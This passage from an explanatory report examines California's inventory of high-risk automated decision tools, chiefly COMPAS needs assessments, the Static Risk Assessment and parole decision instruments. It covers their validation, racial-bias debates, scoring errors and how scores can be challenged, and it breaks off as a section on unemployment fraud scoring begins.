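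The second report was due on January 1, 2026, but it was late. Two Senate committees had hearings scheduled for January 13 on SB 719, a bill that would have extended the inventory to 2032. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), and a separate analysis by staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization both relied on the first report and its count of zero high-risk systems. The Governmental Organization Committee is one of two committees that must by law receive the inventory each year, so the new report had evidently not reached it. Judiciary Committee staff remarked that the count looked odd given the "explosion" of such systems nationwide.

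Lawmakers dropped the extension in June. Davis Vanguard (2026), a local news site, cited the Consumer Federation of California as saying that lawmakers "gutted and amended" the bill on June 10 to deal with connected cars. The department released the second inventory two days later. The other committee that receives the inventory, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had the bill on its June 16 agenda, and its analysis, *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), describes a bill about cars. There is no evidence that anyone timed the report around the bill, but lawmakers dropped the extension before the department had published any entries in the inventory.

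The third report is due on January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology has an online portal, *Legislatively Mandated High Risk ADS Data Collection*, where agencies log in to submit their systems, but the department does not appear to have publicly announced a third survey. In the second report, it committed to maintaining the inventory, continuing to refine its policies and adding a "regulatory compliance" category for tools like the cannabis packaging checker. It did not commit to checking the answers of agencies that declare no systems.

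## COMPAS: the needs assessment given to prisoners

COMPAS, the clearest omission from the first inventory, is a family of software products from Northpointe, a company since renamed equivant. Prisons, jails and courts buy different parts of it for different purposes. Some use it to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and COMPAS is best known for a 2016 dispute about racial bias in those predictions. California's prisons mainly use a different part, which scores "criminogenic needs", meaning problems such as addiction or unemployment that make a return to crime more likely. Evidence about one part does not automatically apply to the other.

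### From the interview to the case plan

New prisoners go first to a reception center, where staff assess them before sending them to a prison. *Automated Needs Assessment Tool*, a section of the prison rules in the California Code of Regulations, requires staff to give everyone a needs assessment there, or at an initial or annual review if they missed it. The section names COMPAS as the current tool. The California State Auditor's *California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2019), an audit of the prisons' rehabilitation programs, found that 93 percent of eligible prisoners had an assessment in the 2017–18 fiscal year.

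The assessment is a one-on-one interview in which staff read out multiple-choice questions and enter the answers. The software then draws a bar chart showing a low, moderate or high need in each area. The interview has 74 questions, according to the entry the corrections department supplied to the California Department of Technology. That matches none of the earlier versions described in the California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2011), an audit of COMPAS, which gives 93 questions for men entering prison and 188 for women, with shorter versions of 45 and 126 questions for people about to leave. The files listed in MuckRock's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* (2019), a page on a public records website, include separate questionnaires for men and women, so 74 may be the count for only one version.

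Staff cannot verify most of the answers. Prisoners can earn credits toward early release by taking part in programs, which gives some of them a reason to exaggerate a problem. Others may hide a problem because the results go into their permanent file. The corrections department says it trains its interviewers and continuously tests whether different staff get the same result for the same person. These tests can catch careless interviewing, but not a false answer that a prisoner repeats.

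The scores do not automatically place prisoners in programs. As the California State Auditor described the process in 2019, each prisoner meets a counselor within two weeks of arriving at their assigned prison. The counselor reviews the scores and proposes programs to a classification committee, which can add the prisoner to waiting lists. A moderate or high score for substance abuse, criminal thinking, anger or family relationships points to a matching class in cognitive behavioral therapy, which is meant to change patterns of thinking and behavior. A score for employment problems points to vocational training.

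The prisons are supposed to give priority to people who have both a moderate to high need and a moderate to high risk of reoffending. The risk level comes from the California Static Risk Assessment. A prisoner with a serious addiction but a low risk score therefore gets lower priority.

Staff use COMPAS again before a prisoner's release. Under the corrections department's *Operations Manual*, the process starts 210 days before the person's earliest possible release date, or 270 days for sex offenders. Staff reassess the person's needs and record a case plan in the COMPAS software, with goals to pursue after release and programs that might help. According to the department's inventory entry, a high score in "Criminal Thinking" or "Substance Abuse" "triggers a referral" to cognitive behavioral treatment or a residential recovery program.

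Staff can override the suggested services, so the process is less automatic than "triggers" implies. In 2011 a parole agent told the California State Auditor that he ignored the assessments because he knew the area better and could recommend free or cheaper services. At the time, parolees did not have to follow their plans, although the department was testing a version that made the plan a condition of parole.

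### Needs scores or recidivism scores

In its June 2026 story, which KQED republished, CalMatters wrote that the corrections department (CDCR) used COMPAS to assign recidivism scores to inmates. The department describes COMPAS as a needs assessment and calls the static risk assessment its "primary risk predictor". It makes the same distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a page for prisoners and their families.

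The history in the 2011 audit explains most of the disagreement. The department originally planned to use COMPAS to assess both risk and needs, and the first version it gave to people nearing parole covered both. But nobody had tested Northpointe's risk scale on California's prisoners. Instead of validating that scale, the department decided to develop its own tool, the static risk assessment, which it began using in February 2009. Eleven months later, it agreed with Northpointe to include the new tool in COMPAS.

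As a result, the COMPAS software can hold a recidivism score that Northpointe's formula did not produce. The CDCR manual still tells staff to store in the software static risk scores they have calculated by hand, along with two assessments for sex offenders. A reporter or a prisoner could easily mistake any of these for a COMPAS score.

Official descriptions of the needs scores vary, but none of them includes a recidivism scale:

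| Source | Areas that COMPAS scores |
|---|---|
| California State Auditor, 2011 | Substance abuse; criminal thinking; family criminality; academic and vocational education; anger and violence |
| California State Auditor, 2019 | Substance abuse; criminal personality; support from family of origin; employment problems; anger and hostility |
| California Code of Regulations, as of 2024 | Substance use disorder; career technical education; education; criminal personality; family criminality; anger and violence |
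| California Department of Technology, 2026 | Substance abuse; antisocial personality or temperament; antisocial cognition; employment or school; finances on reentry; housing instability on reentry |

The last list leaves out anger and family and adds money and housing after release. The most likely reason is that the department based the list on the pre-release version, which also produces the case plan. If so, the inventory does not fully describe the assessment that people take when they enter prison.

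"Needs assessment" is therefore the better description, and CalMatters' wording was probably wrong for the years since 2009. But the department doesn't keep to its own distinction in its entry. It mentions staff who "manually adjust the risk level", and gives the example of a score that is too high because of a very old crime, which sounds like a risk score based on a criminal record. It also says COMPAS identifies "High Risk" individuals for closer supervision on parole. The department may have copied some of this from a general product description without checking it against California's practice.

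According to the entry, a falling needs score "ideally leads to lower supervision levels and more freedom". If parole agents work this way, a high score can bring closer monitoring as well as an offer of help, even if COMPAS only measures needs.

### Tests on California prisoners

In its entry, the corrections department wrote that it "periodically commissions independent researchers" to validate COMPAS, but did not name a study or give a date or result. The latest validation the California State Auditor identified in 2019 was from 2010 and used data on people released between the 2005–06 and 2008–09 fiscal years. It tested whether prisoners got the same needs scores when they were interviewed again, and whether people with higher scores returned to crime more often. COMPAS was generally adequate but fell below the minimum standard for predicting violent crime.

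The most detailed published result comes from Zhang, Roberts and Farabee (2014), in *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*. They followed 91,334 California parolees for up to two years and measured how well COMPAS had predicted new arrests, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen parolee who was re-arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen parolee who was not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

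COMPAS scored 0.70 for predicting arrests of any kind, which researchers conventionally treat as acceptable, and lower for violent offenses. A much simpler model did just as well using four facts from official records: gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests. Zhang and colleagues concluded that existing records might be a cheaper way to estimate risk, although they thought COMPAS was also useful for other things, such as managing cases.

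The developer, equivant, has defended COMPAS by the same standard. In 2018 a study in the journal *Science Advances* found that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as accurately as people recruited online with little or no expertise in criminal justice. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant argued that this result counted in the tool's favor because COMPAS matched an "increasingly accepted" AUC standard of 0.70. That standard is modest, since a tool that just meets it still fails to rank the person who reoffends above the person who doesn't in about three of every ten such pairs. Meeting it also doesn't explain why a prison system should pay for an interview that predicts no better than four facts it already has.

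California has to justify using COMPAS by its needs scores, since a counselor cannot tell from a list of arrests what kind of treatment someone needs. The evidence on those scores is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested how well COMPAS predicts arrests, which the department was already using another tool to do. The 2010 validation tested the needs scores only indirectly, by comparing them with recidivism. People can need drug treatment and never commit another crime, or commit one for unrelated reasons. A more direct test would compare the substance abuse score with a clinician's independent assessment of the same prisoners. No such study in California appears to be public.

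The 2010 results are also old. Between 2010 and 2017 the share of prisoners held for crimes against persons rose from 59 to 76 percent, mainly because the state began sending lower-level offenders to county jails. Judging by the number of questions, the interview has probably changed too. The regulation now specifies a version of COMPAS copyrighted in 2020. It also requires a "validated" tool, but the validation the department can cite was apparently of an earlier version, on a different prison population.

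In 2019 the California State Auditor recommended that the department validate both COMPAS and the static risk assessment by January 2020, and revalidate all its assessment tools at least every five years. In July 2026 the auditor's progress page, *Report 2018-113 Recommendations*, still listed this recommendation as "Pending". The department reports that researchers have revalidated the static risk assessment, so the validation of COMPAS is probably what remains unfinished, though the listed status may be out of date. The department does not appear to have published any validation of COMPAS since 2010.

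A New Mexico jail has moved faster than California's prisons to retest COMPAS, following a 2020 validation with a second study released in 2026. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* lists new pretrial detention policies, a growing share of people booked for felonies and the effects of the pandemic among the reasons for retesting. California's prisons have had at least as much reason to retest. The New Mexico results cannot replace a California study, however, because the jail uses COMPAS for a different purpose, predicting misconduct in custody.

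### The research the department cited

The corrections department cited only one report, the RAND Corporation's *Risk and Needs Assessments in Prisons*, in the parts of the COMPAS entry reserved for research on the tool and its alternatives. According to the department's summary, the report covers assessment tools in general, including the need for validation and staff training, and does not directly compare COMPAS with the static risk assessment. Its main lesson, according to the same summary, is that how well a prison system uses a tool matters more than which tool it buys.

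That advice is useful, but it is not evidence that COMPAS works in California. If anything, the report's emphasis on validation makes the lack of a recent validation look worse. The department cited the 2019 audit in the inventory's entry for the static risk assessment but not in the entry for COMPAS, even though the auditor had criticized both tools in the same passage.

The department also reported no audit results and no figures by race in the space for audits of accuracy, bias and discrimination. It wrote that it uses "several strategies" to reduce the risk of racial bias, and described staff overrides, training and comparison with the static risk score, which it said acts as a "second opinion".

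### What prisons did with the scores

Both audits found that the prisons often did not act on COMPAS assessments. In February 2011, nearly 2,600 prisoners had a moderate to high need for substance abuse treatment according to COMPAS and were close enough to release to qualify, but only 800 such prisoners were in treatment. The treatment program also included 740 people with no COMPAS assessment and 310 whom COMPAS had rated as having a low need. COMPAS scored five kinds of need, but the department had formal programs for only two of them.

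The California State Auditor recommended in 2011 that the department suspend COMPAS until it had adopted proper regulations and a plan to measure the tool's effect on recidivism. The department refused, arguing that it would lose five years of training and momentum. It did adopt a regulation in February 2013, as it reported in the California State Auditor's *Report 2010-124 Recommendation 1 Responses*. It also trained staff to review the needs identified by COMPAS when placing people in programs, according to the auditor's *Report 2010-124 Recommendation 3 Responses*.

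By the second audit, the prisons had many more programs but still had trouble matching people to them. About 24,000 of the people released in 2017–18 had both a moderate to high risk of reoffending and a moderate to high need for at least one program. Of these, 62 percent left prison without starting any program that addressed their needs. The auditor also examined 19 placements at three prisons and found that 15 should not have had priority because the people placed had a low risk, a low need or both. More than 700 others with higher risks and needs were not in any program.

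The waiting lists for rehabilitation programs took no account of either the COMPAS score or the static risk score. In an internal document from March 2018, the department called the list "useless" for assigning people to the programs. It has since changed the system, and the auditor now counts the recommendations on waiting lists and placements as fully implemented.

The second audit also raised doubts about the programs themselves. The California State Auditor compared people released in 2015–16 who had completed at least half of the cognitive behavioral classes they needed with people who needed such classes but were never assigned to any. Within two years, 25 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second had a new conviction. The auditor found no significant overall benefit after adjusting for education, race, age, risk and prison. Among people with a high risk of violent crime,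 however, completing the classes was associated with a 16 percent drop in recidivism.

This result does not isolate the effect of COMPAS, because the assessments may have sent people to the wrong classes, but the classes may also have been poor. The auditor found that 17 percent of the curricula at ten prisons had no good evidence behind them. The department's explanation was that treatment in prison does too little without further treatment after release.

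In a letter quoted in the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1759* (2026), the California Coalition for Women Prisoners cited department data from 2024 on programs led by community organizations. Participants had a recidivism rate of 21.1 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for nonparticipants. However, people who join such programs may be more motivated or less likely to reoffend to begin with. The figures also cannot show whether COMPAS helped, because they are not broken down by assessed need.

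### The ProPublica dispute

The dispute that made COMPAS famous began in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published "Machine Bias". Its reporters had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Broward used the scores in decisions about whether to release people before trial. Its sheriff's office had earlier commissioned a study of the tool, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010). ProPublica checked whether each person faced new criminal charges within two years.

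Among defendants who did not reoffend by this measure, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the company argued that a given score meant about the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data broadly supported this. In both groups, about six in ten of the people COMPAS rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend.

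Some outside researchers sided with the company. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed the Florida data and found no evidence that the scores predicted reoffending differently by race. This does not refute ProPublica's figures, because the two sides measured different things and both could be right.

### Why the two measures conflict

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people each, a tool flags some people in each group as high risk. Police later re-arrest 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. In both groups, the tool flagged 60 percent of the people who were re-arrested, and 60 percent of the people it flagged were re-arrested.

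| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later re-arrests | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People with no re-arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no re-arrest who were flagged. It is 40% in group A (200 of 500) and about 17% in group B (120 of 700). Flagged people are re-arrested at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who are not re-arrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged, which was ProPublica's complaint.

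The same relationship holds for any numbers. If *p* is the share of a group that police re-arrest, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (share of flags that are wrong / share that are right) × share of re-arrests caught

When the last two terms are the same for both groups, the group with the higher re-arrest rate must have the higher false positive rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. The only useful exceptions are when the groups have equal re-arrest rates or when the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

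Changing the tool can equalize the false positive rates, but only by making another measure of accuracy unequal. Suppose the tool still flags 60 percent of the people who are re-arrested in each group. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17 percent would limit the tool to about 86 wrong flags in that group, so 78 percent of its flags there would be right. In group B, only 60 percent would still be right, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B.

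Math alone cannot determine which measure is fairer. Northpointe's measure matters most to an official who has to interpret a score, and ProPublica's to a person who would not have reoffended but may stay in jail because of a score. Both measures treat arrests or charges as proof of who reoffended. If police watch one group more closely, that group will have more arrests for the same behavior, and a tool can appear accurate partly because it predicts whom police watch.

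### What follows for California

The Florida figures should not be applied to California's needs scores because they come from a different scale, which was tested on people awaiting trial and used for decisions about release. Neither ProPublica's analysis nor Northpointe's defense shows whether COMPAS overstates the needs of Black prisoners in California or treats them fairly.

The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. Suppose that half of one group of prisoners and 30 percent of another need drug treatment, and that COMPAS is as accurate as the tool in the example. It would recommend treatment for 40 percent of the people in the first group who do not need it, and for 17 percent of such people in the second. Unequal rates of unnecessary referral would therefore not prove that the tool was badly made.

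A false positive in a pretrial decision can keep someone in jail, but in a prison program it mostly wastes a place in a class, and the prisoner may still earn credit toward release. Missing a real need is usually the more serious error in prison programs. In the example, the tool misses 40 percent of the people who need treatment in each group, and they may lose both the treatment and the credits. A useful study of bias in California would first test whether COMPAS misses real needs more often for some groups than for others. It would also have to check whether high scores lead to stricter parole supervision, because false positives would then do more harm.

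Such a bias could plausibly arise from the topics COMPAS covers, which the department says include family criminality, social isolation and how people spend their leisure time. The answers may partly reflect poverty or heavy policing where someone grew up. This is a reason to test the scores by race, but without results nobody can say whether the effect exists or how large it is.

A prisoner's main protection is a staff override, which the corrections department lists as the way to contest a score. The department also says it trains staff never to rely on the score alone. But an override depends on a counselor deciding that the score is wrong, and the entry does not describe any way for a prisoner to request one. It also omits how often staff override scores and whether they raise or lower them.

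Prisoners could presumably also raise the needs score at their classification hearing. According to the Senate Committee on Public Safety, they must normally be present at their initial hearing, and the classification committee must encourage them to take part and must record the information behind its decision. Prisoners have an explicit right to contest their security score, but the Senate committee's summary of the rules mentions no equivalent right for the needs score.

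Prisoners must also get written notice at least 72 hours before a hearing that could have an "adverse effect" on them. The listed effects include removing someone from a program against their will, but not never offering them a place, which is the likelier result of a needs score that is too low.

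## The static risk score and the parole decision tools

A prisoner's priority for rehabilitation programs depends partly on a second tool, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), which gives a risk score from 1 to 5. "Static" means that the score is based on facts a person cannot change by taking a class or finding a job, mainly their criminal record. A computer calculates the score without an interview. After the prisoner's release, both parts of the department's parole software use the same score.

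### How the software calculates the score

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine built the tool with the corrections department between October 2007 and January 2008. Turner (2018), one of the researchers, explained in *Moving California Corrections from an Offense- to Risk-Based System* that the department lacked data on factors such as education and drug use for many of the people it held. The researchers therefore copied a tool from Washington State that didn't use such data. Washington's researchers had found that it predicted as well as a broader tool that included these factors.

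Washington's tool had 26 items. California dropped the four on juvenile offenses because the state's Department of Justice warned that its juvenile records were unreliable. No company owns the resulting formula, and it costs nothing to use, according to *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*, a profile of the tool by the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The software searches a person's state criminal history and counts felony and misdemeanor convictions by type, as well as violations of probation or parole.
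2. It weights these counts, age and gender to produce three subscores: one for violent felonies, one for property and violent felonies together, and one for any felony.
3. It looks at the violence subscore first and puts everyone with a high one at level 5. Of the people left, those with a high property and violence subscore go to level 4.
4. It sorts everyone else into levels 3, 2 and 1 by the subscore for any felony.

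Levels 3, 4 and 5 therefore differ more in the kind of crime they predict than in the amount of risk. Because of the order of the steps, a single conviction can also move someone near the violence cutoff from level 2 straight to level 5.

The California Code of Regulations' *California Static Risk Assessment* (2010) defines the score as the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. During development, however, the department had decided that conviction was the better measure. *California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Implementation of the Non-Revocable Parole Program* (2011), from the California Office of the Inspector General, which oversees the prisons, gives both predictions for the two lowest risk levels. At level 1, 48 percent of people would be arrested for a felony and 18 percent convicted of one. At level 2, the figures were 69 and 31 percent.

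### How well it predicts

The developers used records of 103,603 people who left California's prisons in the 2002–03 fiscal year. They split the group in half at random, built the formula on one half and tested it on the other. Turner published the conviction rates for the test half:

| Level | Share of people | Convicted of any felony within three years | Convicted of a violent felony within three years |
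|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| 2 (moderate) | 33% | 31% | 7% |
| 3 (high, drug) | 9% | 46% | 8% |
| 4 (high, property) | 19% | 45% | 8% |
| 5 (high, violence) | 17% | 41% | 15% |

The tool did separate people by risk. Those at level 5 were almost four times as likely as those at level 1 to be convicted of a violent felony. But 85 percent of the people at level 5, labeled "high risk violence," had no such conviction within three years. Some may have committed violence that never led to a conviction, though probably not most. The table also implies that only about a third of the people later convicted of a violent felony were at level 5. The rest were at the lower levels, which hold far more people.

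The developers measured overall accuracy with the AUC, a measure also used to test COMPAS. Random guessing scores 0.5. Turner called the result "moderately predictive" and in line with similar tools. The California Office of the Inspector General reported that the researchers had rated the tool moderately predictive for arrests but "weak" for convictions.

Sawyer (2013) reported the same gap in *2 Studies Help CDCR Judge Inmate Risk Level*, an article in a newspaper written by San Quentin prisoners. Prison officials said the reason was that police and parole agents often arrest parolees for violations that never lead to a conviction. If that is right, the score partly predicts how closely the authorities will watch someone.

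Sawyer also gave the developers' results by race. White people and those in the "other" category were more likely than Black and Hispanic people to be at level 1. Within the high-risk drug and violence levels, all these groups were about equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe claimed this kind of fairness for COMPAS in Florida, and it is compatible with unequal false positive rates. Sawyer reported no comparison of men and women. One would be useful because gender is an input, so a man and a woman with identical records can get different scores.

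These results come from people who left prison more than twenty years ago, before California moved many lower-level offenders to county supervision. In 2019, the State Auditor found that nobody had reviewed the tool since 2013, as San Quentin News reported in *State Auditor Reports CDCR Has Been Unsuccessful in Rehabilitation Needs*.

The department now tells the California Department of Technology that UC Irvine has completed a revalidation of "the automation scoring program". To check accuracy, the department and the university run the algorithm separately and compare the output. This can show that the software does the arithmetic correctly, but only a validation study can show whether people at level 5 still commit more violent crime than people at level 2. Irvine may also have done such a study, but the inventory entry gives no date, sample or accuracy figure for it. The CSRA may therefore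 be part of the reason the California State Auditor still lists its validation recommendation as pending.

### The scoring errors of 2010

The best public test of the software came out of a political dispute over "non-revocable" parole, which California began using in January 2010. People released on it had no parole agent and could not be returned to prison for breaking parole rules. Only people at levels 1 and 2 qualified. By April the department had admitted putting hundreds of people in the program by mistake, and legislators asked for an investigation.

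Staff at the California Office of the Inspector General randomly sampled 200 of the 10,134 people the software had cleared for the program. They recalculated each score by hand and found that 47 (23.5 percent) were wrong. Of those 47 people, 31 belonged at levels 3 to 5, including nine at level 5. The department's manual scorers checked 68 of the files, including all 47 with errors, and agreed with the Inspector General's staff on 67.

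Turner dismissed the Inspector General's report as "deeply flawed". She accepted that some criminal histories were incomplete, because the state still kept older records on paper, and that the department had released people by mistake as a result. Her frustration is partly understandable, because the legislator who called for the investigation told her that he supported risk tools as long as they were 100 percent accurate. But the Inspector General's staff were counting wrong calculations, not wrong predictions.

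The department traced 31 of the 47 errors to a faulty table that translated criminal charges into the tool's categories. It said it had fixed the table in July 2010, which would have cut the error rate to about 8 percent. The Inspector General attributed 11 of the remaining errors to parole and probation violations stored in the department's database, which the scoring software could not read. Such violations carried more weight in the felony subscore than any factor except age and gender.

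Neither error rate is a reliable estimate for the tool today. The software has presumably changed since, and the sample included only people it had scored as low or moderate risk. That excluded anyone wrongly placed at level 5, so the test provides almost no evidence of how often the software overstates risk.

The underlying records were poor too. Almost half of the 16.4 million arrests that California recorded between 2000 and 2009 had no documented outcome. The tool counts convictions, so a missing outcome usually makes a score too low. Scores that are too high result from other errors, such as a conviction that belongs to another person or a misdemeanor entered as a felony.

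### The two parole tools

The Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System contains two tools. Parole agents use one when someone breaks a rule of parole and the other when someone becomes eligible to leave parole.

The first is the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument, which California began using in November 2008, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. State rules current in September 2024 still required it for nearly all violations, so leaving it out of the first inventory is very hard to justify. *Exclusions from the Mandatory Use of the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument*, in the California Code of Regulations, lists the few exceptions, which include violations in custody and computer failures.

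The agent enters the violation and its circumstances, and the software fills in the CSRA level. It then combines that level with a severity ranking for the violation, with an increase for some sex offenders, and displays one of five responses. The California Code of Regulations' *Utilization of the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* has examples of each:

- **Least Intensive**: a verbal reprimand, a curfew or more frequent reporting.
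- **Moderately Intensive**: community service, more drug tests or a structured program.
- **Most Intensive A**: drug treatment in custody or mental health services.
- **Most Intensive B**: the parole agent recommends revoking parole.
- **Most Intensive C**: the instrument itself recommends revoking parole.

Two people who commit the same violation can get different recommendations because of their criminal records. The department intended this because it wanted to make sanctions more consistent between agents and to reserve prison places for the people most likely to reoffend.

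An agent who disagrees can choose another response but must cite "stabilizing" factors, such as a steady job, or "destabilizing" ones, such as worsening addiction. An override should not move the response by more than one level. A unit supervisor then reviews the choice and can change it, as can a parole administrator. If the agent seeks revocation, the case goes to court.

The second tool, the Parolee Dynamic Profile, is part of the form for discharge reviews. According to the department's entry in the second inventory, the software combines ratings for the person's housing, employment, compliance with parole conditions and "pro social factors" with the CSRA score, any sex offender assessment, and the current supervision level. The output is either "Retain on Parole" or "Discharge". The entry does not include the weight given to each factor, so a parolee cannot work out from it whether finding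 stable housing would change the recommendation.

The agent can override this recommendation too, by writing a justification. The unit supervisor and district administrator can add their own recommendations. The parole division or the Board of Parole Hearings makes the final decision, depending on the case.

### What happened when agents used the violation tool

Turner's center at Irvine evaluated a pilot of the violation tool in four parole units, and she described the findings as "not particularly positive". Agents departed from the tool's recommendation about a third of the time, often because the recommended treatment was not available locally. In some cases they sought revocation when the tool had recommended a milder response. The tool did not appear to reduce revocations, which was one of its main purposes.

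Many agents decided on a sanction before they entered any data. If the software disagreed, they selected stabilizing or destabilizing factors until the result matched their decision. To justify a harsher response, they most often cited a chronic pattern of violations and a link between the violation and earlier crimes. The CSRA already accounts for the criminal record, so these agents were in effect counting it twice.

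This evaluation deserves some trust because the center that conducted it had also developed the CSRA and had little reason to want a bad result. But the evaluation is old, and agents may have become used to the tool since. The corrections department has newer data. It told the California Department of Technology that it monitors a report on overrides in both directions, but gave no figures from it. It also cited the Irvine evaluation as its research on the system without mentioning the findings.

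The department lists overrides among its protections against bad recommendations, but they protect only if agents override the right cases. Evidence from the federal system gives some reason to doubt that they do. Federal officers can change the risk level that a tool assigns to people under supervision, and *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that these changes did not improve prediction. A federal officer's guess about future crime differs from a California agent's choice of sanction, and an agent may know that a parolee would lose a job by going into custody. Still, an override rate of one in three does not show that agents were catching errors.

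### How one wrong entry affects four decisions

Ray is an invented prisoner serving a sentence for burglary. Years ago a court convicted him of misdemeanor assault, but the county recorded it as a felony. The error pushes his violence subscore just over the cutoff, so the software puts him at level 5 instead of level 2.

The wrong score starts to affect Ray before his release. He wants to join the Male Community Reentry Program, in which men serve the last part of their sentence in a facility outside prison. The department excludes everyone at level 5, and its inventory entry lists no exceptions. The equivalent program for women also excludes those at level 5. The wrong score may also help Ray, because people at moderate and high levels often get priority for job training and other classes inside prison.

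According to the inventory entry, the department designates people at level 5 as "High Control" for supervision after release. The California Code of Regulations' *Determination of Highest Control or Risk Classification* (2011) also puts them in the highest class, together with registered sex offenders. It assigns a temporary 5 to anyone who has no score on release and gives staff five business days to supply the actual score.

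The effect on Ray's day-to-day supervision is less certain. Under *Parole Assessment*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, High Control involves a meeting within three working days of release, monthly home visits, monthly drug tests where testing applies, and regular contact with someone who knows the parolee. But that section reserves the category for violent offenders, sex offenders, gang members and cases with heavy publicity, and does not mention the CSRA. Under the CDCR operations manual, by contrast, Ray would normally spend 60 to 90 days in a transition phase and then move to Category A, which covers levels 3 to 5. "High Control" would apply only if he disappeared from supervision. At level 2, he would normally end up in the less strict Category B. A unit supervisor can change the category in either case.

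The third decision comes after Ray violates parole by moving in with his sister without telling his agent. The violation form automatically fills in his risk score of 5, and the recommended response may be harsher than it would have been with a score of 2. His agent can take his steady job into account, but normally only to lower the response by one level. If the wrong score raised the response by two levels, the agent could correct only half of the error, and the rest would be up to the supervisor or administrator.

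The error counts at least twice at Ray's discharge review, because the calculation includes both his CSRA score and his supervision level, which depends partly on that score. The error may count a third time if he lost his job because of the response to his violation and his employment rating fell as a result. The California Code of Regulations' *Discharge Review Reports* also requires the agent to describe his criminal history elsewhere in the report. If he is not discharged, his next review can be up to a year away.

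The score can also reinforce itself. Closer supervision gives agents more chances to notice violations, and the CSRA counts supervision violations as a factor. If Ray's violation reaches his state criminal history, it can help keep his score high even after somebody corrects the assault entry.

### Who can correct the score

Ray cannot get the error fixed by the corrections department, which uses the score but states in its inventory entry that it "cannot change automated CSRA scores". Ray must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history to the state's Department of Justice.

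This makes some sense for an error like Ray's, because the county holds the original record, and correcting it there should also fix the state's copy, which other agencies use. In 2011 the corrections department was recalculating scores every week from new state data, so a correction could have reached Ray's score fairly quickly. But the entry sets no deadline for the county and does not provide for pausing decisions while the county investigates, so Ray may miss his chance at the reentry program before the county replies.

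The route does not work at all if the record is right and the software is wrong. Most of the errors the Inspector General's staff found in 2010 came from the faulty charge table, which no county could have corrected. The staff could not have detected an error like Ray's, because they recalculated the scores from the same state criminal histories. So it is not known which kind of error is more common.

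"Cannot" also seems too strong. The department calculates some scores by hand, mostly for people whose records are on paper or come from other states. These made up about 4 to 5 percent of scores when the tool was new, and anyone with a manual score can use the department's ordinary appeal process. The department therefore already has staff who could recheck a disputed automated score by hand. It did something similar on a large scale in 2010, when it updated the software and moved about 400 people back to supervised parole. That correction made supervision stricter, and the entry offers no comparable review to someone who thinks a score is too high.

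Parolees have somewhat better ways to challenge the decisions that follow from the score. They get a copy of the violation form, but only after the final decision, within ten working days. Before a discharge review, they can give their agent evidence of work, housing or treatment, according to the corrections department's advice page for parolees, *Review of Persons for Discharge Parole Supervision*. They can appeal factual errors in the discharge report, or write to the Board of Parole Hearings if the board made the decision. Ray could use any of these to show that the assault was a misdemeanor. A sympathetic agent might then override the recommendation, but Ray's score of 5 would stay in the system for the next decision.

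The department's other safeguards for the parole tools are mostly software tests. Staff check that a given combination of charge, CSRA level and sex offender score produces the intended response, and that the discharge ratings produce the intended recommendation. The system would pass both tests even with Ray's wrong score.

### Is the CSRA a "second opinion"?

In its COMPAS entry, the corrections department argues that using the two tools together reduces the danger of relying on a single "black box", because staff can see whether the scores align.

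The comparison can sometimes be useful because staff cannot verify most interview answers and it gives them an independent source of information. If a prisoner denies any drug problem but is at level 3, the level for likely drug offenses, a second conversation is worthwhile.

COMPAS, as California uses it, estimates what help a person needs, while the CSRA estimates the chance of a felony arrest, so neither is a second opinion on the other in the usual sense. Someone with a severe addiction and one conviction can correctly score high on COMPAS and low on the CSRA, and an older man with a long record and no current problems might do the reverse. Whether the two scores match therefore does not show whether the tools are right.

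Comparing two *risk* scores would be a fairer test, but California replaced the risk scales in COMPAS with the CSRA, so a counselor who looked in the COMPAS software for a second risk score would probably find the CSRA again.

The entry also does not explain what staff should do when the scores disagree. Staff can override the services that COMPAS suggests, but they cannot change an automated CSRA score. People who score moderate or high on both tools get priority for programs, so those whose scores disagree usually get lower priority.

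## Fraud scoring of unemployment claims

The Employment Development Department uses Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect to score unemployment insurance claims for signs of fraud. The tool grew out of software from Pondera Solutions, which Thomson Reuters bought in March 2020. The department began using Thomson Reuters' fraud detection in December 2020, and within weeks it had stopped payments on more than a million claims.

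### How the system scores a claim

In the entry it supplied to the California Department of Technology, the employment department described a process that works roughly like this:

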